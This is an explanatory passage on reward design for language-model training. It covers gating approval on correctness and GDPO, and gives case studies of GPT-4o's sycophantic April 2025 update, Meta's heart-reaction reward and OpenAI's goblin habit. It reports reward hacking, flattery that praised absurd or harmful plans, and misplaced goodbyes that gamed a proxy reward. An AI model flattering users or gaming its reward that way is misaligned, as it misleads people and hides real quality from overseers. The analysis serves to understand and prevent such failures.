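The preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general model, rather than from users. The model compared each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It instructed the model to write its own answer first, look for mistakes, and then consider whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise. This is quite different from a thumbs-up, because few users solve the problem themselves before clicking. R1 is therefore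 little evidence of what happens when a developer trains on ordinary users' ratings.

The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. It lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text at this stage. If the batch size stayed at 32 prompts with 16 responses each, the last 400 steps covered 12,800 prompts and about 205,000 responses.

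DeepSeek set this limit because it had seen reward hacking with the helpfulness reward. A supplement on reward hacking shows the reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming competition problems, falls. The curve resembles those that Gao and colleagues measured with their gold model, but here the fall was in programming, which the helpfulness model didn't score. Training on the helpfulness reward can therefore harm programming performance even when the two kinds of prompts are kept separate.

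DeepSeek published scores for Dev3, the version of R1 just before this last stage:

| Test | Dev3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (win rate) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1746 | 2029 |
| SimpleQA (facts, English) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-SimpleQA (facts, Chinese) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

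Scores on the two preference tests rose by 25.5 and 16.7 points, while AIME rose by 1.7, about half a problem out of 30. Accuracy in mathematics and programming did not fall, so a short period of preference training seems compatible with strong reasoning. The table doesn't separate the effect of the last 400 steps from that of the 1,300 before them, which trained reasoning alone. The gain on Codeforces, for example, may come entirely from those earlier steps.

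The preference tests may also show larger gains than human readers would see. In both tests, a GPT-4 model picks the better of two answers, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's judging instructions to produce its own training preferences, so R1 was trained on judgments much like those used to test it. R1 also did well with human voters. A week after its release, it shared first place in a Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, based on people's votes between two anonymous models. But DeepSeek doesn't report a Chatbot Arena result for Dev3, so we can't tell from the votes how much the last stage contributed.

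DeepSeek concludes that reinforcement learning remains hard to scale up for tasks that lack a reliable reward, such as writing. For those tasks, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples and ran only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

### Gating approval on correctness

A gate lets one signal count only when another passes. If approval counts only for correct answers, the reward in the example becomes

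$$R = c\,(1 + 0.5a) - 0.2k$$

where c is correctness, a is approval and k is cost. A and C keep their scores of 1.16 and 1.19, but B falls from 0.43 to −0.02 and D from 0.13 to −0.12. Raising the approval weight can no longer lift B above A. Even at an absurd weight of 10, A scores 4.96 and C 7.84, while B stays at −0.02.

When every answer is correct, a gated reward ranks them by approval and efficiency, as a sum does. C beats A whenever the approval weight is above 0.4, so a high weight still favours less efficient answers. If all the answers are wrong, approval drops out, but efficiency still ranks B above D, which trains the policy to give wrong answers more efficiently. Wang and colleagues' conciseness reward avoids this by giving every wrong answer zero.

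Wang and colleagues' experiments also give the most direct comparison between a gate and a sum. When they added the conciseness score to the correctness reward instead of gating it, correctness on their validation problems fell by 9.8 per cent. It fell by 3.9 per cent when they removed the gradual fading of the conciseness reward and by 4.9 per cent when they removed the adjustment for difficulty, so the gate mattered more than either.

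Gating also helped with the length reward, where changing the weight had previously made little difference. Liu and colleagues gave the point for staying within 4,000 tokens only to correct answers. Answers no longer shortened abruptly at the start of training, and correctness fell only slightly before recovering. The weight also began to work as intended, with the share of overlong answers rising steadily as the weight was lowered from 1 to 0.25.

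Some developers use a whole group of answers to decide whether to reward brevity. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a length reward that applies only if at least two answers in the group are correct and the model's success rate is close to the best it has reached on that kind of problem. The reward grows with the success rate, so the pressure to be brief is weakest on hard questions.

A less strict version still gives wrong answers some reward for approval, but never enough to outscore a correct one. Suppose wrong answers earn from 0 to 0.2 and correct ones from 0.8 to 1, depending on approval. A then scores 0.88 and C 0.94, while B scores 0.18 and D 0.10. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses a similar reward, in which a verifier sorts answers into groups and a reward model ranks them only within each group. This lets the policy learn even when every answer is wrong, which helps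 if the better-liked wrong answers are closer to a solution but does harm if they are only more persuasive.

To test its reward model, *Hybrid Reinforcement* took each question with both right and wrong answers and calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The median was 0.92, but the mean was only 0.79, and about a fifth of the questions were at or below 0.7. The reward model usually agreed with the verifier, but on some questions it was of little help or misleading.

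A correctness gate is only as reliable as its verifier. If the verifier mistakenly passes B, B receives the correctness reward and its full approval reward, for a total of 1.43, the highest of the four. If the verifier rejects a correct answer because of its format, the answer loses both rewards. A gate therefore works well for arithmetic but poorly for questions where the verifier is a language model biased toward confident answers. A correctness gate cannot apply to requests with no correct answer.

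A threshold on a reward model's score is even less reliable. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a model on scores from a public reward model and applied a length penalty only when the score was positive. But the zero point of these scores is arbitrary, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean a good answer. In one dataset the paper considered, both the preferred and the rejected responses received high positive scores.

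### Setting a minimum for one signal

A developer can set a minimum for correctness, instead of giving it a fixed weight, and optimise the other signals subject to that minimum. In the example, the aim might be to maximise the average of 0.5a − 0.2k while keeping at least 80 per cent of answers correct. Developers usually do this by adding λc to the reward. During training, the software raises λ when accuracy falls below 80 per cent and lowers it when accuracy is above.

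Without any credit for correctness, answer A scores 0.16, B 0.43, C 0.19 and D 0.13. With no KL penalty, the best policy that meets the minimum writes C 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent of the time. λ settles at 0.24, where C's score of 0.19 + 0.24 equals B's 0.43. The method's main attraction is that the developer never has to guess λ.

The example also shows the main weakness of this method, which is that a minimum for average correctness allows the policy to give the pleasing wrong answer one time in five. Over many questions, the policy could meet the target by answering the easy ones correctly and giving pleasing wrong answers to the hard ones. A minimum of 100 per cent would prevent this, but no model gets every question right, so λ would keep rising until approval and efficiency hardly mattered.

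A developer can instead set a minimum for each answer, which turns the constraint into a gate. In the general form given by Liu and colleagues, one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold. In their programming experiments, an answer had to pass every test before it could earn the length reward. A lower threshold would let nearly correct programs earn it too, which might help early in training but would also reward the model when it leaves bugs unfixed.

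The minimum can apply to approval instead. Suppose an answer earns its correctness reward only if its approval is at least 0.5, and approval does not otherwise affect the reward. C then wins with 0.84, because A's approval of 0.4 is too low. Once the policy passes the threshold, more flattery earns it no extra reward. However, an accurate but unwelcome answer gets no credit, and for some questions, such as whether a business plan will fail, every accurate answer may be unwelcome.

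Safe RLHF, an earlier method that *GDPO* discusses, also uses changing weights: it collects human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separately and adjusts the balance between them during training.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, changes the order of two steps in GRPO. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. GDPO normalises each reward first and then adds the results. If answer i has a score of r<sub>k,i</sub> on signal k, its advantage is

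$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

The software then normalises these advantages across the whole batch of questions, which stops them from growing as the developer adds more rewards.

Liu and colleagues argue for this with an example in which two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. The first answer fails both. If the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in either case, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between the two cases. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so passing both has twice the effect of passing one.

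They also object that a sum doesn't show how much each reward contributed to it. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves that GRPO can't distinguish two answers with the same weighted sum. In the running example, a correct answer with approval of 0.64 and cost of 0.8 has the same total as A, 1.16. This objection is weaker than the first, because if the weights reflect what the developer wants, the two answers are equally good and should have the same advantage.

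Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, doesn't always preserve the differences between answers. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. The totals are all 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from these answers. They state that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, but with equal weights they are, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

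GDPO's most useful property is that each signal's weight is closer to its actual influence. The table shows the four answers' advantages with weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.2, before GDPO's last step across the batch. In the final column, approval also counts only when the answer is correct.

| Answer | GRPO on the sum | GDPO | GDPO with gated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.94 | +0.57 | +1.37 |
| B | −0.65 | −0.06 | −1.24 |
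| C | +1.01 | +0.93 | +1.46 |
| D | −1.30 | −1.45 | −1.59 |

GDPO hardly discourages the wrong answer B, because approval now has half of correctness's influence, matching its weight, up from a fifth in the summed reward. B's advantage becomes positive at approval weights above 0.54 and exceeds A's above 0.74. With the summed reward, B overtook A only above 1.96. A developer who switches from GRPO to GDPO without choosing new weights could therefore make a model more sycophantic. Gating approval also prevents this here, since it keeps B below A at any approval weight.

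When every answer in a group is correct, approval and efficiency decide which answers the policy learns to prefer under both GRPO and GDPO, but under GDPO their weights also affect how strongly it learns. GRPO gives every group with unequal rewards the same spread of advantages, regardless of the weights. GDPO's last step uses one standard deviation for the whole batch, so if the developer cuts the approval and efficiency weights to a tenth, an all-correct group has roughly a tenth of its former effect relative to groups where correctness varies.

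GDPO divides each reward by its own spread, which magnifies small differences when the scores are close together. Approval scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce the same normalised values as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the reward model can't reliably distinguish answers whose scores differ by 0.01, GDPO gives its noise the same weight as a real preference.

### What GDPO achieved in experiments

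Liu and colleagues first trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for making the right calls and another for using the right format. Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy when trained with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. They then tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This version distinguishes total rewards of 1 and 2, but accuracy was 29.3 per cent and the model never learned the format.

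In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and answers of up to 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, with and without the gate. But without the gate, both methods made the model less accurate than before training. The gate raised GRPO's accuracy by 3.1 points and GDPO's by 4.6, so it mattered about as much as the choice between the two methods. AIME has only 30 problems, so a lead of 2.3 points over the original model amounts to less than one problem. On four other mathematics tests with the ungated reward, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two and GDPO on the other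 two, so the claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong for accuracy alone.

The programming experiments added a third reward for code that runs without errors. With all three rewards, GDPO and GRPO passed nearly the same share of tests, but GDPO's answers had fewer errors and were less often too long. Fewer errors did not always mean more passed tests, because a program can run without errors and still give the wrong answer. On Taco, one of the four sets of problems, adding the third reward reduced the share of GDPO's programs with errors from 36.2 to 28.0 per cent, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4 to 45.1 per cent.

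*Two is better than one* provides some independent support for normalising rewards separately. With two rewards and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, separate normalisation kept accuracy near its peak throughout training, while accuracy peaked early and then declined when the rewards were simply added. However, none of Liu and colleagues' experiments used an approval signal, and format, length and program errors are much easier to check than approval.

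Later work has begun to modify GDPO. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adjusts each reward's weight according to how close the reward is to its maximum, so that training focuses less on rewards the model has already mastered. It also shows that GDPO differs from GRPO even with a single reward. For example, if answers differ in only a quarter of the groups in a batch, GDPO's final normalisation doubles the advantages in those groups. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a normalisation based on the correlations between rewards, which can be added to GDPO, though the paper doesn't claim that this always helps.

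### What recent recipes do

Developers who publish their training recipes disagree most about whether to reward approval at all. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses no approval reward. A program could check the answer to every prompt used in reinforcement learning, so the developers saw no reason to add a reward model whose noise might dominate training. Leaving out the approval reward avoids over-optimising for approval, but also limits reinforcement learning to tasks with a clear right answer.

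*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, covers a wider range of tasks. Its developers used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat, with rewards from both verifiers and language-model judges. They included chat to keep the model useful for general requests while it learned to reason.

The developers of A.X K2 also gave different tasks different rewards. Programs checked whether the model followed explicit instructions, such as a required format, and whether it called tools correctly. For human preference, a language model scored each answer using a reference answer from a stronger model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes a relative length penalty applied only to datasets that tended to produce wordy answers. The developers used no KL penalty, so they relied on the mixture of tasks to limit over-optimisation. R1's developers instead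 kept a small KL penalty and stopped preference training after 400 steps.

DeepSeek-R1's reward did not penalize length. According to *GDPO*, DeepSeek-V3.2 combines rule-based rewards for results with length penalties and a reward for consistent language, and its version of GRPO no longer divides by the standard deviation.

In the recipes that include approval, a model produces the approval score. *Olmo 3* and A.X K2 use language models as judges, while *Rufus-Air* uses an existing public reward model instead of collecting new human labels. *Rufus-Air* also takes prompts from a well-known human preference dataset, but doesn't use the human choices during reinforcement learning. A judge with a reference answer can detect mistakes that a user would miss and can score every answer the policy writes, but it can't measure whether the person who asked the question was satisfied.

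## What happened when chatbot makers rewarded being liked?

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on its users' reactions, and Meta did the same with a version of Llama 3. Neither was a reasoning model, and both companies have described the side effects. OpenAI later rewarded a playful personality rather than users' reactions, and the resulting odd habit spread to other models, including reasoning models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

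OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For such updates, it often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April 2025 update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

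Each change had looked beneficial by itself. On 2 May, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It didn't say what that signal was. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

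Adding a new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower on the primary signal and 0.4 points higher on the thumbs signal. Flattery then lowers the total reward by 0.3 points when the thumbs signal has a weight of 0 and by 0.1 at a weight of 0.5, but raises it by 0.1 at a weight of 1. If the reference model flatters 30 per cent of the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy flatters 2 per cent of the time at a thumbs weight of 0, 14 per cent at 0.5 and 54 per cent at 1.

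Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. None of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model and the developer compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users.

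Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe the selection in more detail, drawing on the *New York Times*'s interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, when those versions were A/B tested, users preferred the responses of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

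Choosing the version that users like best is a form of best-of-n sampling, applied to whole models instead of single responses. The A/B tests also relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, so they couldn't provide the independent check on quality needed to guard against over-optimisation.

Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said HH felt slightly off. They weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

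The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and advised the user to invest $30,000 in it. OpenAI said that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

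By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

It is unclear why users liked the model in the A/B tests but complained after the launch. Most users may have continued to like it. The loudest complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and neither of the company's two accounts gives average ratings for the days after launch. Users may also have tired of repeated praise. This would fit OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

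### How much of it was due to the thumbs data?

OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted its reward signals, how many ratings it used or how large the differences in its A/B tests were. It also didn't publish an ablation, an experiment that repeats the training with one change left out. Without an ablation that leaves out the thumbs reward, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data and how much from the other changes.

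The published accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams examined what went into HH and found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious, calling its assessment early and saying that each of the changes may have contributed.

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, an earlier version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

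If the April update was the first to reward thumbs-up, that reward can't explain GG's sycophancy. But in its first statement, OpenAI describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so GG may have learned from such feedback in another form. Either way, some of the sycophancy predated the April update and remained after OpenAI withdrew it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, whereas GG remained in use afterwards, so the harm can't be attributed to the withdrawn update alone. The cases also don't show how often such crises would have happened with a less sycophantic model.

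### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception, hallucination and unreliable behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions and let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would announce small updates and their known limitations, because it had said little about the April update, which it had expected to be subtle. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities.

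The next major model had a reward aimed directly at the problem. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI took conversations typical of ChatGPT's traffic, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these results on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
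| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users. OpenAI called this measurement preliminary, but it is better evidence than the score on fixed prompts because it used a random sample of responses to real users. OpenAI had trained the models to do well on a sycophancy score, and didn't say in the card how closely that score resembled the one used for testing. The baseline was the latest GPT-4o, so the figures don't show how GPT-5 compares with the version withdrawn in April.

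*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit of chatbots, describes many users who had become attached to GPT-4o and complained that GPT-5 lacked the rapport they'd had with it. Altman announced that paying users would get GPT-4o back. OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". In its announcement of the change, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

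In October 2025, Altman announced a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. That month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A company can therefore penalise sycophancy in training and still face pressure to choose the model that people like more.

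OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update of 3 October 2025. It reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted in conversations with distressed users. By the release of GPT-5.1, it had added delusions, mania and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests.

Later tests use simulated users whose messages depend on the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that these conversations can reveal problems that appear only in long exchanges, and that the test checks every reply, not just the last. This better reflects how people talk to a chatbot for hours. But the tests look for serious harm, so a model could pass them and still tell a student that a weak essay is excellent.

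### Meta's heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta varied the weight given to users' approval while keeping the rest of the training the same. They measured approval by the hearts that users gave to messages from the company's chatbot, Meta AI. To give a heart, users have to hold a finger on the message and select it, which they do for only about 0.1 per cent of messages.

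The researchers picked hearts partly because they were linked to retention. They counted people as retained if they were still active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot, and they controlled for how much each person had used it on the first day. Hearts had the strongest positive link with retention, thumbs-up had a weaker positive link, and thumbs-down had a negative one. These are correlations, and people who already enjoyed the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

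They then trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a message would get a heart. Of its million training examples, 10 per cent had hearts, a much larger share than in real use. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, though most were probably acceptable to readers who hadn't bothered to react.

On new conversations, the reward model scored a message that had received a heart above one that hadn't 85 per cent of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions had produced in A/B tests, so it predicted hearts well for ordinary updates. But Meta hadn't trained any of the ten versions to raise the score, so the result couldn't show how well the score would predict hearts for a policy trained to raise it.

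The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. When Han and colleagues read messages with hearts, they found encouraging replies, friendly endings and facts that users seemed to think were correct. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style. The model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the data reduced this bias only slightly, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

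Meta trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on hearts from users was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. A reward model trained on expert annotators' choices scored helpfulness. Each reward had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the model generated four responses, and Meta trained it on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

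| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses with "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The safety violations and wrongful refusals come from special sets of test prompts, so they aren't rates for everyday conversations.

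Because hearts are rare, the increases are small in absolute terms. Users gave about 1,000 hearts per million prompts with the baseline, 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the moderate version runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts, so the true gain could be close to zero. For the aggressive version, it runs from 187 to 374. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many.

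The predicted chance of a heart rose by 18 per cent for the moderate version and 33 per cent for the aggressive one, in both cases more than the real rate rose. Some overstatement is to be expected after training on a proxy, but the comparison is rough because the reward model was trained on data that greatly overrepresented hearts.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one. Because the score's zero point is arbitrary, it is more meaningful to use the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how often an annotator would prefer the baseline. If the gap were the same on every prompt, an annotator would prefer the baseline to the moderate version about 52 per cent of the time and to the aggressive version about 56 per cent of the time, so even the aggressive version would still win many comparisons.

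Both versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but the length of their responses changed by no more than 2 per cent. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation, which were also the main sources of hearts in the training data. The study gives no retention figures for the three versions, so it doesn't test the original reason for choosing hearts. People may have given more hearts without being any more likely to return.

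### Why goodbyes paid

People often give a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Goodbyes tend to come at the end of satisfying conversations, but they don't make them satisfying. The reward model learned the association, so the policy could earn a higher score by saying goodbye at any point.

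In one example, the moderate version answered a user's greeting with a farewell. When another user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye after each message. These goodbyes were most common when a prompt was unclear or contained no real request. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, another sign that they had learned to close conversations.

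Selection can spread a phrase like "bye" quickly. When 0.72 per cent of responses contain "bye", about 2.8 per cent of groups of four include at least one that does. If the software always picked a response with "bye" and the policy copied it faithfully, one round of training could raise the baseline's rate to that of the aggressive version. The real run lasted about 10,000 steps, so it must have favoured goodbyes much less strongly.

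Goodbyes probably account for little of the 28 per cent rise in hearts. The share of messages with "bye" grew by about 2 percentage points, so even if each extra goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, the overall rate would rise by only about 2 per cent. The chatbot's more cheerful tone, though harder to notice than the goodbyes, is a more likely explanation for most of the gain.

Han and colleagues suggest gating the heart score, so that it counts only when the helpfulness score is high. In their experiment, the heart and helpfulness rewards used separate prompts, so a goodbye in reply to a greeting could score well on hearts without being penalized as unhelpful. With gating, that response would need high scores from both reward models. A goodbye would still be rewarded when the user was leaving. The researchers left gating for future work, so the study doesn't show whether the helpfulness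 model would give low scores to enough of the misplaced goodbyes.

They compared several weights and limited the one on hearts. They saw no repeated goodbyes from the version with a moderate weight and considered it a healthy balance. But its use of "bye" had nearly tripled, so the lower weight reduced the overuse without eliminating it.

### A playful personality and its goblins

OpenAI's promise to offer a choice of personalities led to a different problem. One option in ChatGPT, called Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor. OpenAI trained its models in this style with a reward that scored how well a response suited the personality. The case shows how far the effects of a reward for style can spread. It can't show how people react to flattery, because the reward didn't come from users' ratings.

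OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the first clear signs to November 2025. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and mentions of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

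The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Those responses may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the reward favoured the words themselves. The model would learn much the same thing either way, because in a method such as basic GRPO, every token in a high-scoring response, including any creature words, gets the same advantage.

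OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it, though from a much lower starting point. The same parameters produce responses with and without the prompt, and nothing in the reward confined the habit to responses with it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) has since used goblins as a test case for how trained habits carry over from one system prompt to another.

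Reused training data can spread a habit further. Developers sometimes use responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for fine-tuning. If some of those responses mention goblins, the next model learns to imitate that too. It then produces more responses that mention goblins, and these can end up in the next set of examples, so the habit can continue without the original reward.

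OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The reused examples would explain this pattern well, but OpenAI doesn't report training a comparable model without them, so how much they contributed is unknown.

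OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins then fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*, the comparison site LMArena, which used no such instruction, also found that GPT-5.5 produced more of these words.

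### What the developers measured, missed and changed

| | GPT-4o update | Meta's heart reward | Nerdy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | General ability, users' ratings and return visits | Hearts, helpfulness, safety and length | Creature words, once people had noticed them |
| Missed | Sycophancy | Goodbyes, which the reward model favoured | The reward's preference for creature words, and its spread |
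| Changed | Withdrew the update, then trained against sycophancy | Favoured a lower weight and proposed a gate | Removed the reward and filtered the data |

Meta's study is the best evidence about the effect of a particular reward, because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, whereas OpenAI made several changes to GPT-4o at once and investigated after the launch. Meta also had a separate helpfulness score, which fell as hearts rose and so revealed a problem that users' reactions alone couldn't show. OpenAI's testers gave a similar warning about GPT-4o, but they didn't quantify it, and the company had no agreed way to weigh it against an A/B test.

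The remedies also differ in how long they last. A system prompt takes effect immediately, but OpenAI acknowledges that prompts change a model's behaviour less than further training does. Rolling back a model removes only what the latest update added, which is why GPT-4o remained sycophantic after its rollback. Removing a reward doesn't help if the next model learns from responses the reward has already shaped, so the developer also has to clean the data.

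Goblins were relatively easy to clean out of the data because a text search can find the word, and a person can then decide whether the creature belongs there. OpenAI found, for example, that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Flattery is much harder to filter because "That's a good plan" may be an honest judgement or an empty compliment, and the only way to tell is to assess the plan.

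## Does users' behaviour make a better signal than their ratings?

Few users make the extra click to give a thumbs-up. But people who use a model for work also accept its suggestions, undo its edits, repeat their requests, complain and come back the next day. Developers can turn these actions into rewards. Behaviour covers many more users than ratings do, and some of it depends on whether the answer worked. Each kind of behaviour also has causes unrelated to quality.

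| Behaviour | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | It looked right | The user didn't read it, or planned to fix it later |
| Keeping an edit | It survived later checks | Nobody checked it |
| Rephrasing a request | The first answer missed the point | The user had a new idea |
| Complaining | Something went wrong | The user is mistaken |
| Returning | The product is useful | Habit, or a taste for flattery |

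### What accepted code shows

A programmer can accept a suggestion after a glance, before running it, so acceptance is not much better than a rating. An edit that is still there a day later is often better evidence, because someone has run the program or a colleague has reviewed it. A complaint that quotes an error message comes closest to a correctness check, since the computer produced the error. Whether a user returns is furthest from a correctness check because it depends on the whole product. Rewarding heart reactions at Meta, which were linked to retention, still led to misplaced goodbyes.

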